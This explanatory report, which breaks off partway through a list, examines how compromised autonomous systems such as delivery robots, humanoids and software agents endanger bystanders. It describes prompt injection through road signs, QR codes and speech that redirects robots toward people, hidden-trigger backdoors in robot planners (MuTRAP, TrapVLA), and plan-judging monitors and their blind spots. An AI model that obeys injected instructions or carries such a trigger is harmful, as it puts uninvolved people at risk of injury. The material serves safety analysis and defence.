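# Hazards that compromised autonomous systems pose to bystanders and other agents

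## What it means for an autonomous system to be compromised, and who is exposed

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without a person approving each action. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, drones, and software agents that read email, browse the web and make purchases for their owners. Such a system is compromised when someone or something other than its rightful operator has altered its data, software, behaviour or control. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) described volunteering to lie on the ground while a security researcher in Germany drove a 200-pound mower onto his chest with its blades still. Hollister did not own the mower and had never used it. Many of the people a compromised system can hurt have also never owned or used it, and they have not agreed to the risk.

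### Sensing, deciding and acting

*Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, by Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, distinguishes conventional automated machines, which work through a predefined set of tasks, from autonomous ones, which make decisions independently and adapt to unforeseen changes. An autonomous system works in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software uses the measurements to estimate what is where, and a planner picks an action. A robot carries out the action with motors and brakes, while a software agent does so by calling other programs. The sensors then measure the changed surroundings and the cycle repeats, many times a second in a robot.

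An autonomous system acts on what it senses, so an error that would be harmless on a screen can injure someone. A photo-sorting program that mistakes a child for a bollard produces a wrong label, but in a vehicle the same mistake goes straight to the planner, and the vehicle is closer to the child by the time the sensors deliver a better reading. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that learn, note that perception software can be harmless on its own but hazardous once it drives motors, because physical motion can amplify a failure before anything corrects it. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a flaw in a web application, which leaks data, with a flaw in a robot, which can harm the person standing beside it. This contrast is slightly too simple now that software agents hold payment accounts and send messages, but it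 is right about bodily injury.

Autonomy also removes the human operator who could compensate for a malfunction in real time, as Hamad and colleagues note. When a sensor fails in a driverless delivery vehicle, there is no driver to brake, and the first person in a position to notice may be the pedestrian in front of it.

Whether a malfunction endangers anyone depends on where the system is and what it is doing. A hazard is therefore a system state that can lead to harm under the given circumstances. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) gives the example of a car whose satellite positioning has been corrupted by an attacker, which poses a different level of risk when it is parked than when it is on a motorway.

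### Three kinds of breach

An integrity breach is an alteration of the system's data, software or trained model. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, an essay on the vocabulary of safety and security, imagines an attacker who gets past the signature check on a car's software updates and installs a version with a changed perception threshold, the setting that decides how strong a signal must be before the car treats something as real. The car still starts, steers and brakes, but it fails to register some of what is in front of it. False data from outside is also an integrity breach, even if the car's software is unaltered, because it too makes the car's estimate of its surroundings wrong.

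In a behaviour breach, the system pursues the wrong action even though its software is intact, so comparing the program with the maker's release would reveal nothing. The most common route in systems built on language models is prompt injection, in which text or other input makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. For example, an assistant opens a web page to check a price and forwards its owner's contacts because a sentence on the page tells it to. The problem is harder for robots because the input need not look hostile. Feng and colleagues warn that an instruction with no explicitly harmful language can still cause hazardous physical actions. A filter on wording would miss such an instruction. A robot asked to clear a table quickly, for instance, might sweep a full kettle towards someone sitting there. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*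 (Colledanchise, 2021) was already treating behavioural weaknesses as a separate subject.

In a control breach, someone else is operating a system's control functions or the rightful operator no longer can. Control functions are the parts that command, limit or stop the system, such as steering, a speed limit or an emergency stop. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a demonstration of both. About a minute after a security expert began the attack, a humanoid robot stopped responding to its controller. Then, on the expert's command, it rushed at the reporter swinging its fist.

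The second half of that definition is easy to overlook. NVD's *CVE-2026-7413 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a hidden remote-access route in the firmware of Yarbo, the maker of Hollister's mower. Users cannot turn it off in the settings, and it survives a factory reset. Such a route is a weakness that becomes a compromise only when an outsider uses it. But an owner who discovers the intruder cannot close the route, and changing a password would not restore the owner's control.

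One attack can involve all three kinds. A tampered update (integrity) may install a remote-access route (control), and whoever uses it may then give the planner misleading instructions (behaviour). The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Reinstalling clean software fixes the altered threshold in Zhao's example, but it won't stop an assistant that has followed instructions on one hostile web page from following those on the next.

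### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, while security is protection against deliberate interference. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) reports a more exact definition of safety from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on which many safety standards rest. Under this definition, a system is safe when it carries no intolerable risk, and the size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The definition does not exclude harm caused by an attacker.

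Writers disagree about where to draw the line between safety and security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw it by intent, defining AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Zhao, following the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, draws it by direction. Safety concerns what the system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns what the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao concedes that this definition is incomplete, but it is more useful for protecting bystanders, because they are part of the surroundings whatever anyone intended. A safety engineer who read the intent-based definition strictly might leave sabotage to another department. Lin and colleagues do not read it that way. When an attacker hijacks a car and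 it crashes, they count the hijacking as a security breach and the crash as a safety failure.

Interference with a vehicle's sensors can be both a security incident and a safety incident. Many vehicles measure distance with LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their return. An attacker who interferes with the returning light can create a false obstacle or hide a real one, and Hamad and colleagues list collisions with vehicles and pedestrians among the possible results. Such a collision is a security incident because the interference was deliberate, and a safety incident because the vehicle hit someone. Feng and colleagues add that an unlucky reflection can trigger the same perceptual failure as an attacker's laser pulse. In either case, the planner receives the same wrong distance and a person in the road faces the same danger.

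If the outcome is the same, why keep two words? Mostly because a defence against accidents can be worthless against an opponent. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message $m$ that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message:

$$S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$$

Bob computes the same function on the message that arrives, $m'$, and compares the result with $S$. Random noise will nearly always produce a mismatch. An attacker who swaps the message, however, can also compute the checksum of the replacement and send that along with it, and Bob's comparison succeeds. Alice needs a message authentication code instead,

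$$S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$$

which nobody can feasibly produce for a new message without the secret key $k$. Even this protects only the message. If the light reaching a LiDAR is already false, a perfectly authenticated channel will deliver a false distance, and Hamad and colleagues accordingly argue that many sensor weaknesses need checks on the physical signal itself.

According to *The Conscience Fallacy*, safety work has a stopping point, the residual risk that society tolerates, although people reassess it as conditions change. Security work against an opponent who adapts has no such stopping point, only acceptance criteria that the system's owner chooses. A company can therefore meet every security target it set for itself and still leave bystanders with a risk that nobody asked them about.

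Safety and security specialists who work separately can miss how one affects the other. In Zhao's example of the altered threshold, the car's maker claims that every hazardous scenario it identified has a countermeasure. A reviewer thinking only of accidents would ask whether the list of scenarios is complete, but would have no reason to ask for evidence that the update signatures work, even though a forged update would invalidate the claim. Zhao also points out that safety provisions, such as remote diagnostics and emergency maintenance passwords, can give an attacker a way in. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Impact of security on safety*, guidance from the University of York, advises developers to consider the effects of security throughout the safety work on a robot because attacks can create hazards.

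### Harm with no attacker

In this report, "loss of intended behaviour" means that a system has stopped doing what its makers and operators meant it to do, whether because of an attack or a fault. At the end of August 2026, several delivery robots from the company Coco blocked a Chicago pavement. The company attributed this to an error that made the robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). People who can't step round such a cluster, such as wheelchair users, might have to go into the road. In *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, Ulanoff (2026) wrote about footage of a worse case, in which a humanoid robot accidentally kicked a child in the chest.

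*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) counts software agents' benign errors and coordination failures as safety hazards even when no adversary is present. Sometimes no component is at fault. Hamad and Steinhorst describe self-driving cars that each try to get through a traffic jam as fast as possible. One car might gain ground by moving so close to its neighbours that their safety routines make them give way. This would be legal, and every program would be running as written.

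A bystander cannot tell whether a system has been attacked or is malfunctioning, and for the first few minutes the operator often cannot either. Protection that starts only after someone confirms an intrusion will come too late for some of the people it was meant to protect. It will never start for a child kicked by a malfunctioning robot, because there is no intrusion to confirm.

### The bystander's position

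A bystander is a person within reach of a system's effects who neither operates it nor agreed to its use. Aviation regulators had to define nearly the same person to write rules for drones. EASA's *Who is an 'uninvolved person'?*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency, treats a person as uninvolved in a flight unless they have given explicit consent, have received instructions and safety precautions for an emergency, and are not busy with something else. The British wording, in CAA's *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions*, addresses malfunction more directly by requiring the instructions to cover what to do if the aircraft exhibits "any unplanned behaviour".

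Consent matters morally, but briefing and attention are what keep people from being hit. In *Flying Drones close to people*, EASA expects involved people to know where the drone is at all times and to be ready to protect themselves and others if it behaves unexpectedly. Hollister came close to meeting that standard when he lay in front of the mower. He had agreed to it, he knew what was about to happen, and he was on a video call with the researcher who could back the machine off. A neighbour's child on the same lawn would not have agreed to the risk, known what was about to happen, or been in contact with the researcher.

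Some people fall in between. A customer collecting a meal from a delivery robot has agreed to its use, and so is not a bystander in the sense above, but has probably not been told what to do if the robot lurches forward. Without such instructions, the customer has little more physical protection than someone who never agreed to the robot's use.

Bystanders also lack a dependable way to stop the system. They do not have the app or the password, and they may not know whom to call. A stop button on the casing helps only someone who can reach it, and it may not keep the machine stopped. According to Hollister, the researcher said that a remote command could release the mower's stop button. The remaining option is to stand in the way, which carries legal as well as physical risks. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, profiled Carolyn Marvin, a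 78-year-old in Philadelphia who regularly stepped in front of delivery robots. Marvin was protesting against robots that worked as intended, so her case does not show how police would treat someone blocking a compromised one, but it suggests that a passer-by who is unsure whether a robot is malfunctioning has a reason to hesitate.

Software agents can affect people at any distance. A person whose address is in someone else's mailbox is exposed to whatever that mailbox's assistant does. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* defines harm to include harm to third parties, and gives financial loss, breaches of privacy and damage to reputation as examples.

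### Harm to other agents

A compromised system also endangers the other robots, vehicles and software agents that meet it, exchange messages with it or rely on it. The most obvious harm is damage from a collision. Infection is worse because each infected machine becomes another source of harm. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese maker Unitree. They warned, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and compromise them without further human action.

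Deception works without changing the victim's software. Vehicles approaching a junction may exchange position and speed data to avoid collisions, and Hamad and Steinhorst observe that a participant can exploit the trust this requires. Encryption and signatures do not rule this out, because they establish only who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. A vehicle can still send a correctly signed message that gives a false position.

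The remaining harm is loss of service, in which a compromised agent stops another from doing its job by blocking its path, flooding it with requests or holding up the messages it needs. Hamad and Steinhorst describe attacks that delay the signals machines use to synchronise their clocks, without changing the signals' content. Such attacks can disrupt every task that depends on timing. Harms to agents matter even if a robot or a program has no interests of its own, because people own these agents, depend on them and, in the case of a deceived car, ride in them.

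### A delivery robot as the running example

Such machines usually belong to a fleet, meaning many units of one product that share software, credentials or a cloud service, so one weakness can affect thousands of them. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer a vacuum cleaner with a game controller. He extracted the digital token that proved ownership of one device and found that it gave him access to thousands of others. Yarbo has since promised to give each of its machines separate credentials, so that one affected device cannot endanger the entire fleet.

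The example from here on is an invented 40 kg delivery robot that travels on pavements among pedestrians. Its software limits it to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, but its motors could drive it at 6 m/s, about the speed of a cyclist in town. The operator runs a fleet of 500.

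## Tracing how a breach of a machine leads to injury

An engineer who wants to know whether a breach of the delivery robot could hurt anyone has to trace the breach to a specific injury, such as the robot failing to brake and breaking the ankle of someone stepping off a bus. The engineer can then ask which part should have prevented that injury, whereas "the robot could be hacked" is too vague to act on.

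### From entry point to injured person

Feng and colleagues divide a robot into four layers, which can guide this search. The physical interaction layer holds the sensors, motors, power supply and low-level wiring. Above it, the system and middleware layer holds the operating system, the drivers and the middleware, the software that passes readings and commands between the robot's programs. The algorithm and decision layer handles perception, planning and motion control, and includes any language model. The cloud-edge and data layer covers remote updates, training data and the services that connect a robot to its fleet. The layers meet at identifiable interfaces, so an engineer can examine whether the receiving layer at each interface checks what it receives.

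For the delivery robot, the search has five steps:

1. List the entry points in every layer. These include the cameras and LiDAR, the maintenance socket, the Bluetooth and mobile links, the remote operator's console, the update service and the training data. Safety features such as a remote stop belong on the list too.
2. For each entry point, write down the first thing an outsider could change, such as a measured distance, a goal, a speed setting or the arrival time of a message.
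3. Follow that change through perception, planning and motor control, noting any check that would catch it. Some routes skip one or more of these stages.
4. Describe the movement that results, with its speed, direction and duration.
5. Name the person in the way, what they are doing and the injury they suffer. If nobody can be within reach, record what keeps people out.

Searching backwards from an injury can reveal entry points missing from the list. If the injury is a crushed foot, the engineer asks which wheel commands could cause it and then which programs can issue them.

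Feng and colleagues trace three chains from breach to injury, one starting with false sensor signals, one with injected commands and one with contaminated training data. They offer these as illustrations and leave a full classification to future research. A command that arrives late or never arrives needs a separate chain, because its content may be entirely correct.

### False sensor input

Suppose an attacker hides a pedestrian from the delivery robot's LiDAR. The perception system detects no one, so the planner keeps the robot at 1.5 m/s, and the wheels carry out a valid command. The robot hits the pedestrian from behind, causing a fall that breaks the pedestrian's wrist. A check on the commands would find nothing wrong, since 1.5 m/s is the permitted speed.

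The opposite error is detecting an obstacle that isn't there, which makes the robot brake. Feng and colleagues' sensor chain ends in such an emergency stop. Stopping is usually the safe response, but on a shared path a cyclist close behind the robot may go over the handlebars.

Attacks can also target components other than LiDAR. Feng and colleagues collect published attacks, including some that make perception software classify a red traffic light as green, some that use road markings to steer a vehicle off its path, and some that corrupt a drone's velocity readings until it crashes.

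Attackers can also mislead robots whose models read text by placing written instructions where the robots' cameras will see them. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026) carries a summary of one such attack, CHAI. It consistently outperformed earlier attacks in tests on software agents for emergency drone landing, autonomous driving and aerial tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle.

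A LiDAR attack gives the planner a false measurement, which a second sensor might reveal. Comparing camera images would not protect a robot from a misleading sign, because the sign is really there and every camera would record it. The error occurs when the model treats the sign's words as an instruction from someone entitled to give one.

A team called BT6 demonstrated the same error on a four-legged robot at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, in a talk titled *Kinetic Prompt Injection*. According to a Russian news report, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), the team used a Unitree Go2 with two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. Their only inputs were through the robot's own camera and microphone, and they did not break into the controller, steal a password or alter the firmware. In one experiment, phrases spoken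 nearby became part of the model's context and led it to choose more aggressive behaviour. In another, the robot's behaviour changed markedly after it read a QR code with an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump.

Antipov's headline says that the robot attacked a person, but the article doesn't report any injury or say how often the attacks succeeded. The demonstration does show that a printed code can change how a real machine moves, and it is easy to imagine how that could lead to injury. The person in black shoes could be an older man waiting at a crossing, and the attack could break his hip.

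BT6 sorted the failures into three classes. In the first, an outsider's instruction makes the robot move against its task or its safety requirements. In the second, the outsider replaces the operator as the source of commands. In the third, the instruction leads the robot to ignore, postpone or reinterpret later commands, which is especially dangerous for a bystander because the later command may be "stop". BT6 also examined the Go2's firmware and found a built-in skill labelled attack_people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. Anyone tracing a breach should therefore list everything the robot can do, including functions the operator never uses.

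Robots other than Unitree's robot dog are also vulnerable to spoken commands. Researchers used spoken commands alone to hijack a commercially available humanoid, which then struck a mannequin, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. The delivery robot would have the same weakness if its operator added a language model to read notes such as "leave at the side gate". An attacker could then use a sticker on a lamp post to give it commands.

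### A corrupted planner

An attacker can also compromise a planner before the robot is deployed. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University (2025) hid a trigger in robot planners so that one extra word in a request would produce a harmful plan. They exploited a common way of adapting a language model to a job. One large model on a central server serves many robots, and a developer trains a small set of numbers, called a soft prompt, for each kind of work. The soft prompt accompanies every request and steers the model's answers. The team altered only the soft prompt, so inspecting the central model would not reveal the trigger.

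An attacker would have to supply the training data for the soft prompt or gain access to the tuning process, but would not have to touch the robot or the server. The corrupted training is meant to make requests containing a trigger produce the attacker's plan, while other requests still produce ordinary plans. Across seven language models, the attack's success score was between 97.3% and 100% when a trigger was present, and accuracy on requests without a trigger was at least 99.4%.

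The team also ran five of the models' plans for six ordinary household tasks in a simulator. For all five models, average success was slightly higher after the attack than before, though results for individual tasks varied widely in both directions. An operator who tested the compromised planner on ordinary tasks would therefore have approved it.

In the physical demonstration, the researchers asked a robot arm on a wheeled base to serve an apple and added an invented trigger word to the request. The resulting plan had the robot put the apple on a cutting board, then pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. The run showed that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but it did not test whether the robot could catch a hand that moved away or whether a force limit would have stopped the blade.

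This route can injure a person only if someone corrupts the tuning and a trigger word later reaches the planner. In a delivery fleet, the trigger word could be in the free-text note that a customer sends with an order. The altered plan might make the robot drive off as soon as its lid opens, injuring a recipient who has an arm in the compartment.

The attack also has a flaw that a tester could use. Planners trained with ten triggers produced the harmful plan for up to 2.5% of words that were *not* triggers. If that rate held for random words, and each trial were independent, the chance of seeing at least one harmful plan in 100 trials would be

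$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{100} \approx 0.92$$

This is a best case for the tester. Triggers chosen by older methods had accidental activation rates as high as 71.6%, so the team's main technical advance was to make the attack harder to trigger by accident. A more careful attacker might reduce the rate further.

Several of the same researchers then built a defence in which a second language model judges a plan before the robot carries it out (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026, *PROTEA*). Harmful plans can be hard to detect because each step may look innocent. In their example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. In the simplest version, the second model assesses the whole plan at once. In the full version, it first discards irrelevant objects, then checks one action at a time while recording what has happened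 to each remaining object.

The researchers tested the defence on household plans into which they had inserted harmful behaviour. Two measures matter:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful plans flagged}}{\text{all harmful plans}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful plans flagged}}{\text{all plans flagged}}$$

With the simple version, recall depended heavily on which model was used as the judge. Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the harmful plans and GPT-4o-mini 94.0%, while Phi-4 caught only 50.7%. Precision was at least 90% for all six models. The step-by-step version improved recall in the three weaker models, especially when many harmless actions separated the harmful ones. In the three stronger models, it did not really improve recall, which ranged from 85.6% to 94.6%, and it caused many more false alarms. Grok-3-mini's precision fell from 92.9% to 68.9%, partly because it flagged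 acts such as walking towards a bin. In real use, where nearly every plan is harmless, false alarms would make up an even larger share of all alarms.

These results are of little use for assessing the knife case, because the test plans covered fire, electrical hazards, damage to property, harm to animals, lost belongings and poisoning, but had no category for cutting or striking a person. The defence also depends on the judge being trustworthy and having an accurate description of the room. If a false sensor reading has removed a person from that description, the judge will approve a plan in which the machine runs into them. The judges tested were small or older models. Current models may well do better, but they would have the same problem if given a false description.

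Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. It produces no written plan for a judge to read, so a defence has to work on the motion itself. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes a backdoor in such a model and tests it on a physical robot arm. With a normal instruction, the arm completed its pick-and-place task. When a trigger phrase preceded the same instruction, the arm followed a path to a failure that the attacker had chosen in advance. The attacker did not need to alter what the cameras saw or intervene during the movement.

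### Direct motor commands

The shortest route to injury skips perception and planning altogether. In the version that Feng and colleagues describe, an unauthorised program joins the robot's internal message network and sends a false speed setting, and the motor exceeds its safe range. The delivery robot is vulnerable because its 1.5 m/s limit exists only in software. An intruder who can get past that software has the full 6 m/s available. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed:

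$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A 40 kg robot has 45 J of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s and 720 J at 6 m/s. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates 225 J for a 50 kg four-legged robot moving at 3 m/s and considers that enough to cause severe injury in an uncontrolled collision. A compromised robot could hit a child standing outside a shop and fracture the child's leg or skull.

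In *Cybersecurity AI* (March 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues looked for routes from breach to injury in three consumer robots: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and a HOBOT window cleaner. They used CAI, an AI tool for security testing, and gave it only the name of each product to start with. CAI searched for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and helped develop working attacks. Human operators guided the work and stepped in when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud services.

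The team reported 38 flaws: 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. They rated 16 as critical, 14 as high, 6 as medium and 2 as low. The most serious flaws were basic. The lawnmower's maintenance service gave anyone on the local network full control of its computer without a password. Every mower in the fleet also used the same credentials for the manufacturer's message server, which still had its default administrator password. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted Bluetooth connections from strangers.

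Not all of these findings demonstrate a way to hurt someone. The table separates what the team did from what they concluded could happen as a result.

| Robot | Demonstrated | Inferred | Person at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower | Full control of the test machine's computer; a list of 267 connected mowers; the ability to send commands to any of them | Bodily harm from a mower under a stranger's control | Anyone on the lawn |
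| Exoskeleton | Bluetooth connection without pairing; retrieval of owners' personal data | Reversal of the motors through a number-handling error that the team found by reading the code | The wearer |
| Window cleaner | Sixteen commands without a login, including motor control; an update service that accepted unsigned test data | Loss of suction while the robot is on a window | Anyone below |

The window cleaner poses the clearest danger to bystanders. The researchers showed that a stranger could command its motors, but did not report making one drop from a window. A safety rope, if the owner had fitted one, would keep a dropped machine from reaching anyone below. The attacker would also have to be nearby. The paper's range of about 70 m comes from the datasheet of the window cleaner's radio module, not from an attack carried out at that distance. IOActive, where one of the paper's co-authors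 works, also applies the 70 m figure to the exoskeleton, but the paper does not.

The total of 38 includes two data-protection failings that could not injure anyone and a fault that appeared only once. The researchers assigned the severity ratings themselves, and the tool's developer, Alias Robotics, also sells protection for robots. The evidence supports a substantial saving of expert time, but far less than the paper implies when it suggests that such findings once took months. The paper's own estimates are about seven hours with the tool and 33 hours for experts, and a separate human team obtained similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours.

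Manufacturers responded differently to such reports. Hypershell told the team that it was not accepting vulnerability reports, while Unitree paid bounties to Olivier Laflamme, another of the paper's co-authors, for a separate discovery. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) recounts how Laflamme, from Bluetooth range and without a password, gained full control of the computer that runs a G1 humanoid's movement. Unitree corrected its cloud service in July 2026 and released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked this.

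### Delayed or blocked commands

An attacker can cause an injury by delaying a correct command. Legged robots are especially sensitive to delay. A wheeled robot that stops receiving commands can stand still, but a walking robot has to keep correcting its balance, 100 to 1,000 times a second according to Sabouri. On stairs, each foot has to land before the body's weight moves past the point where that foot can support it. Sabouri reports that a communication delay of 50 ms can make a four-legged robot step too late and tumble, endangering anyone below it on the stairs.

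Sabouri also describes delays of 50 to 200 ms as acceptable for an operator with a handheld controller. The two statements are compatible if the robot balances itself and the operator only chooses where it goes. A delay on the operator's link would then matter much less than one between the robot's own sensors, computer and legs. Whether the 50 ms figure applies therefore depends on which messages an attacker can delay. The evidence is also thin, since only 15 of the survey's roughly 130 sources tested their findings on four-legged robots. Most of the rest come from cars, drones and other machines.

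For the wheeled delivery robot, the effect of a delay is easier to calculate. Before a late stop command takes effect, the robot travels a distance

$$d = vt$$

Delaying the stop command by 200 ms lengthens the robot's stopping distance by 30 cm at its normal speed of 1.5 m/s and by 1.2 m at 6 m/s. Thirty centimetres is enough to carry the robot over a kerb and into the path of a cyclist. If the attacker blocks the command completely, the robot keeps going until its own sensors stop it or it hits something.

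Some of the flaws already described allow this kind of blocking. The window cleaner accepts only one Bluetooth connection at a time, so a stranger who connects first can keep the owner out. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a more serious case in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. An attacker on the local network could cut off the operator and prevent them from regaining control. Another flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity agency that published the flaws, had no fix to report.

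An attacker who can trigger a robot's emergency stop can make the robot more dangerous. Sabouri warns that stopping a four-legged robot in mid-stride can cause an uncontrolled fall. A false stop can also be dangerous for a wheeled robot. If the delivery robot halts halfway across a road, a driver may swerve around it and hit someone on the other side. Each trace should therefore cover both a missing stop command and a false one.

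### How many known flaws could hurt someone

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. The group's first analysis, which Modern Robotics & A.I. summarised, used data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 recorded flaws that the group assessed, an attacker could exploit 897 (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. A locked casing therefore does little to protect bystanders from most of these flaws.

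Of the 255 robot records, 167 (65.5%) described flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group confirmed a fix for only 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the remaining robot flaws may have undocumented fixes.

The group judged that 81 of the 255 robot records (31.8%) could have serious physical safety effects. This figure doesn't count injuries or proven attacks. It also doesn't measure the probability that a given robot is dangerous, because the database contains only flaws that someone looked for and published. A manufacturer that invites outside testing may have more entries than one that turns researchers away. An operator can learn more by checking whether any of the 81 records applies to its own model and whether that flaw could lead to someone being injured.

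Counts of exposed machines need similar care. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a researcher who found that credentials from one Shark vacuum could control others. Over 24 hours, about 674,000 serial numbers gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature, but the researcher took control of only one other vacuum, which he also owned. SharkNinja has fixed the flaw on its servers, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it.

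### Incidents that reached people

In the best-known attack on a moving vehicle, in July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a journalist at *Wired*, was driving it on a motorway near St Louis. They got in through the car's internet-connected entertainment system. The Jeep slowed in front of drivers who, unlike Greenberg, had not agreed to take part. Fiat Chrysler later recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

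UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to all new cars sold in the European Union since July 2024, now requires manufacturers to show that they manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. Weaknesses remain, often in the online services connected to cars. In 2024 Sam Curry and other researchers found a flaw in a Kia web portal, since fixed, that let them locate, unlock and start cars, though not steer or brake them.

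In May 2024, strangers hijacked Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several US cities. Australia's ABC News reported that hijackers shouted racist abuse through one vacuum in front of a Minnesota family and used another to chase a dog around a Los Angeles home. That August, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note, the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that attackers could hijack Ecovacs robots over Bluetooth and turn on their cameras and microphones. The May hijackings frightened people and violated their privacy. A robot vacuum is too light and slow to do much worse to most adults, but the same control over a 40 kg delivery robot would be far more dangerous.

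Robots have killed people without any attack. IOActive describes the death of a woman when an industrial robot restarted at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama, and its researchers argued in 2017 that a deliberate attack could produce the same result. Her death shows that the last step from breach to injury, a motor starting while someone is within reach, can be fatal, but it is not evidence that an intruder has ever caused such a restart.

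The published accounts of the robot demonstrations described here report no injured bystanders. The researchers used a toy hand, a mannequin and machines under their own control. But deliberate interference with other machinery has hurt people. In January 2008, according to press reports, a 14-year-old in the Polish city of Łódź used an adapted television remote control to switch the points on a tram network, derailing four trams and injuring twelve people. The trams had drivers, so this was not an attack on an autonomous system, but the passengers, like a pedestrian beside a hijacked robot, had no control over what happened.

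Cases involving robots may also be hard to recognise. A hidden trigger or a brief sensor attack can leave the software looking normal, and someone knocked down by a delivery robot has no access to its logs. Unless an investigator preserves those logs and looks for an intrusion, the injury will probably be recorded as an accident.

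## Rating the risk to people outside the system

An operator that traces every route from breach to injury will probably find more than it can close at once, and must decide which to deal with first. Two of the methods below, security-informed HAZOP and STPA-Sec, identify dangerous states and their causes. The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for road vehicles, then scores each threat. All three can protect bystanders, but only if the people using them include bystanders among the possible victims.

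### Security-informed HAZOP

A HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a structured meeting in which engineers examine a design one connection at a time. For each connection, they go through a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" or "late", and ask what would happen if the data deviated in that way. They record the possible causes, the resulting hazard and the existing protections. The security-informed version adds malicious acts to the possible causes, security guide words to the list and security specialists to the meeting. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy recommends a mixed team because judging whether someone could exploit a weakness, and what would happen if they did, takes both engineering and security expertise.

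Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, applied the method to a modified Yamaha golf cart, in a project supported by a University of York programme. The cart was a prototype taxi for private land, with cameras and LiDAR to detect obstacles. One row of the team's hazard log covers the link from the camera:

| Guide word | Deviation | Causes | Hazard | Protections |
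|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | No image from the camera | Hardware failure; tampering with the lens | Unnecessary emergency stop | LiDAR cross-check and pre-test checks; the team recommended diagnostics for a dead feed and for poor images |

The team also assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the cart, since anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. Such an attacker could falsify the target speed and crash the cart into obstacles that its LiDAR had already detected, or trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

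The camera row ends with the unnecessary stop and omits anyone the stop could hurt, such as a cyclist close behind. To protect bystanders, the delivery robot's team should add a column for the people at risk. They should also test each listed protection. In the project's laboratory tests of the same cart, the LiDAR sometimes missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or misjudged its distance, so the LiDAR cross-check may be weaker than it appears in the log.

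Working through one connection at a time can also miss an attack that spans many connections. If an intruder sends the same valid "proceed" command to all 500 delivery robots, no single link carries an abnormal value, so the guide words may not prompt anyone to consider the attack.

### STPA-Sec

In STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts first agree on the losses they will not accept, such as the death or serious injury of a pedestrian. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as a robot moving faster than walking pace within reach of people.

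Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. For the delivery robot, it runs from the remote operator through the fleet server and the planner to the motor controller and wheels. The analysts take each command in the diagram and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "stop", these might be:

- Nobody gives the command when a child is in front of the robot.
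- Someone gives it while the robot is crossing a road.
- It arrives too late to prevent a collision.
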